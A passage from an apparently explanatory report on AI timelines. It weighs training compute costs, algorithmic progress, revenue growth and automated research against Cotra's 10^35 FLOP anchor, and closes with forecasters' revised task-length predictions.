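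- The next breakthrough is many orders of magnitude away, and larger models earn too little to pay for themselves. Developers have to wait decades for cheaper hardware.

At mid-2026 rental prices, $700 million buys about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. After six years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, that is equivalent to 3 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra's target of 10^35 FLOP is still about 350,000 times larger.

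| What happens after 2026 | Growth per year | Years to 10^35 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms keep their recent pace | 10.8-fold | 5 |
| Spending stays flat, algorithms keep their pace | 4.2-fold | 9 |
| Spending stays flat, algorithms improve 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 21 |
| Only hardware improves | 1.4-fold | 38 |

The second row is probably optimistic. If the best new methods help mainly in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, flat spending would also slow algorithmic progress. The first row requires a single training run costing about $115 billion in 2031 or 2032, more than the average yearly cost of Anthropic's five largest computing contracts.

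### What could keep growth going

Rising revenue is the simplest way to lift the spending limit. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If even that slower rate lasted, revenue would more than quadruple each year, growing faster than the cost of training runs has been. On this evidence, the third future looks less likely than it did a few years ago, when hardly anyone was paying for these models.

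If the final run remains a tenth of a developer's research compute, a $115 billion run still implies more than $1 trillion of research compute. Only a company with revenue on that scale, or investors who expected such revenue soon, could pay for this. The market is large enough in principle, at $87 trillion a year by Mahoney's estimate. But AI would have to take over a noticeable part of the world's paid work before the training run that is meant to make this possible. Developers would therefore need a series of models, each useful enough to bring in the money for the next.

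Automated research could keep algorithms improving after spending levels off, even without more chips. Whether it does depends on timing and on how well extra research labour substitutes for experiments, which remains unsettled. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends the trend in task length and finds that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Automation might then start to speed up AI research substantially, but the post also projects that growth in compute will begin slowing at about the same time.

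Forecasters have adjusted their methods accordingly. The AI Futures Model estimates when a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It originally relied on METR's task lengths. Its August 2026 revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also uses data on how much AI speeds up research and how much revenue it earns, and gives slightly earlier dates than before.

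Cotra now relies on task lengths too. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. By March she had raised this to more than 100 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, so that a leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by no more than a quarter. She thought this much more likely within three to five years, when growth in spending would also be reaching its limits.
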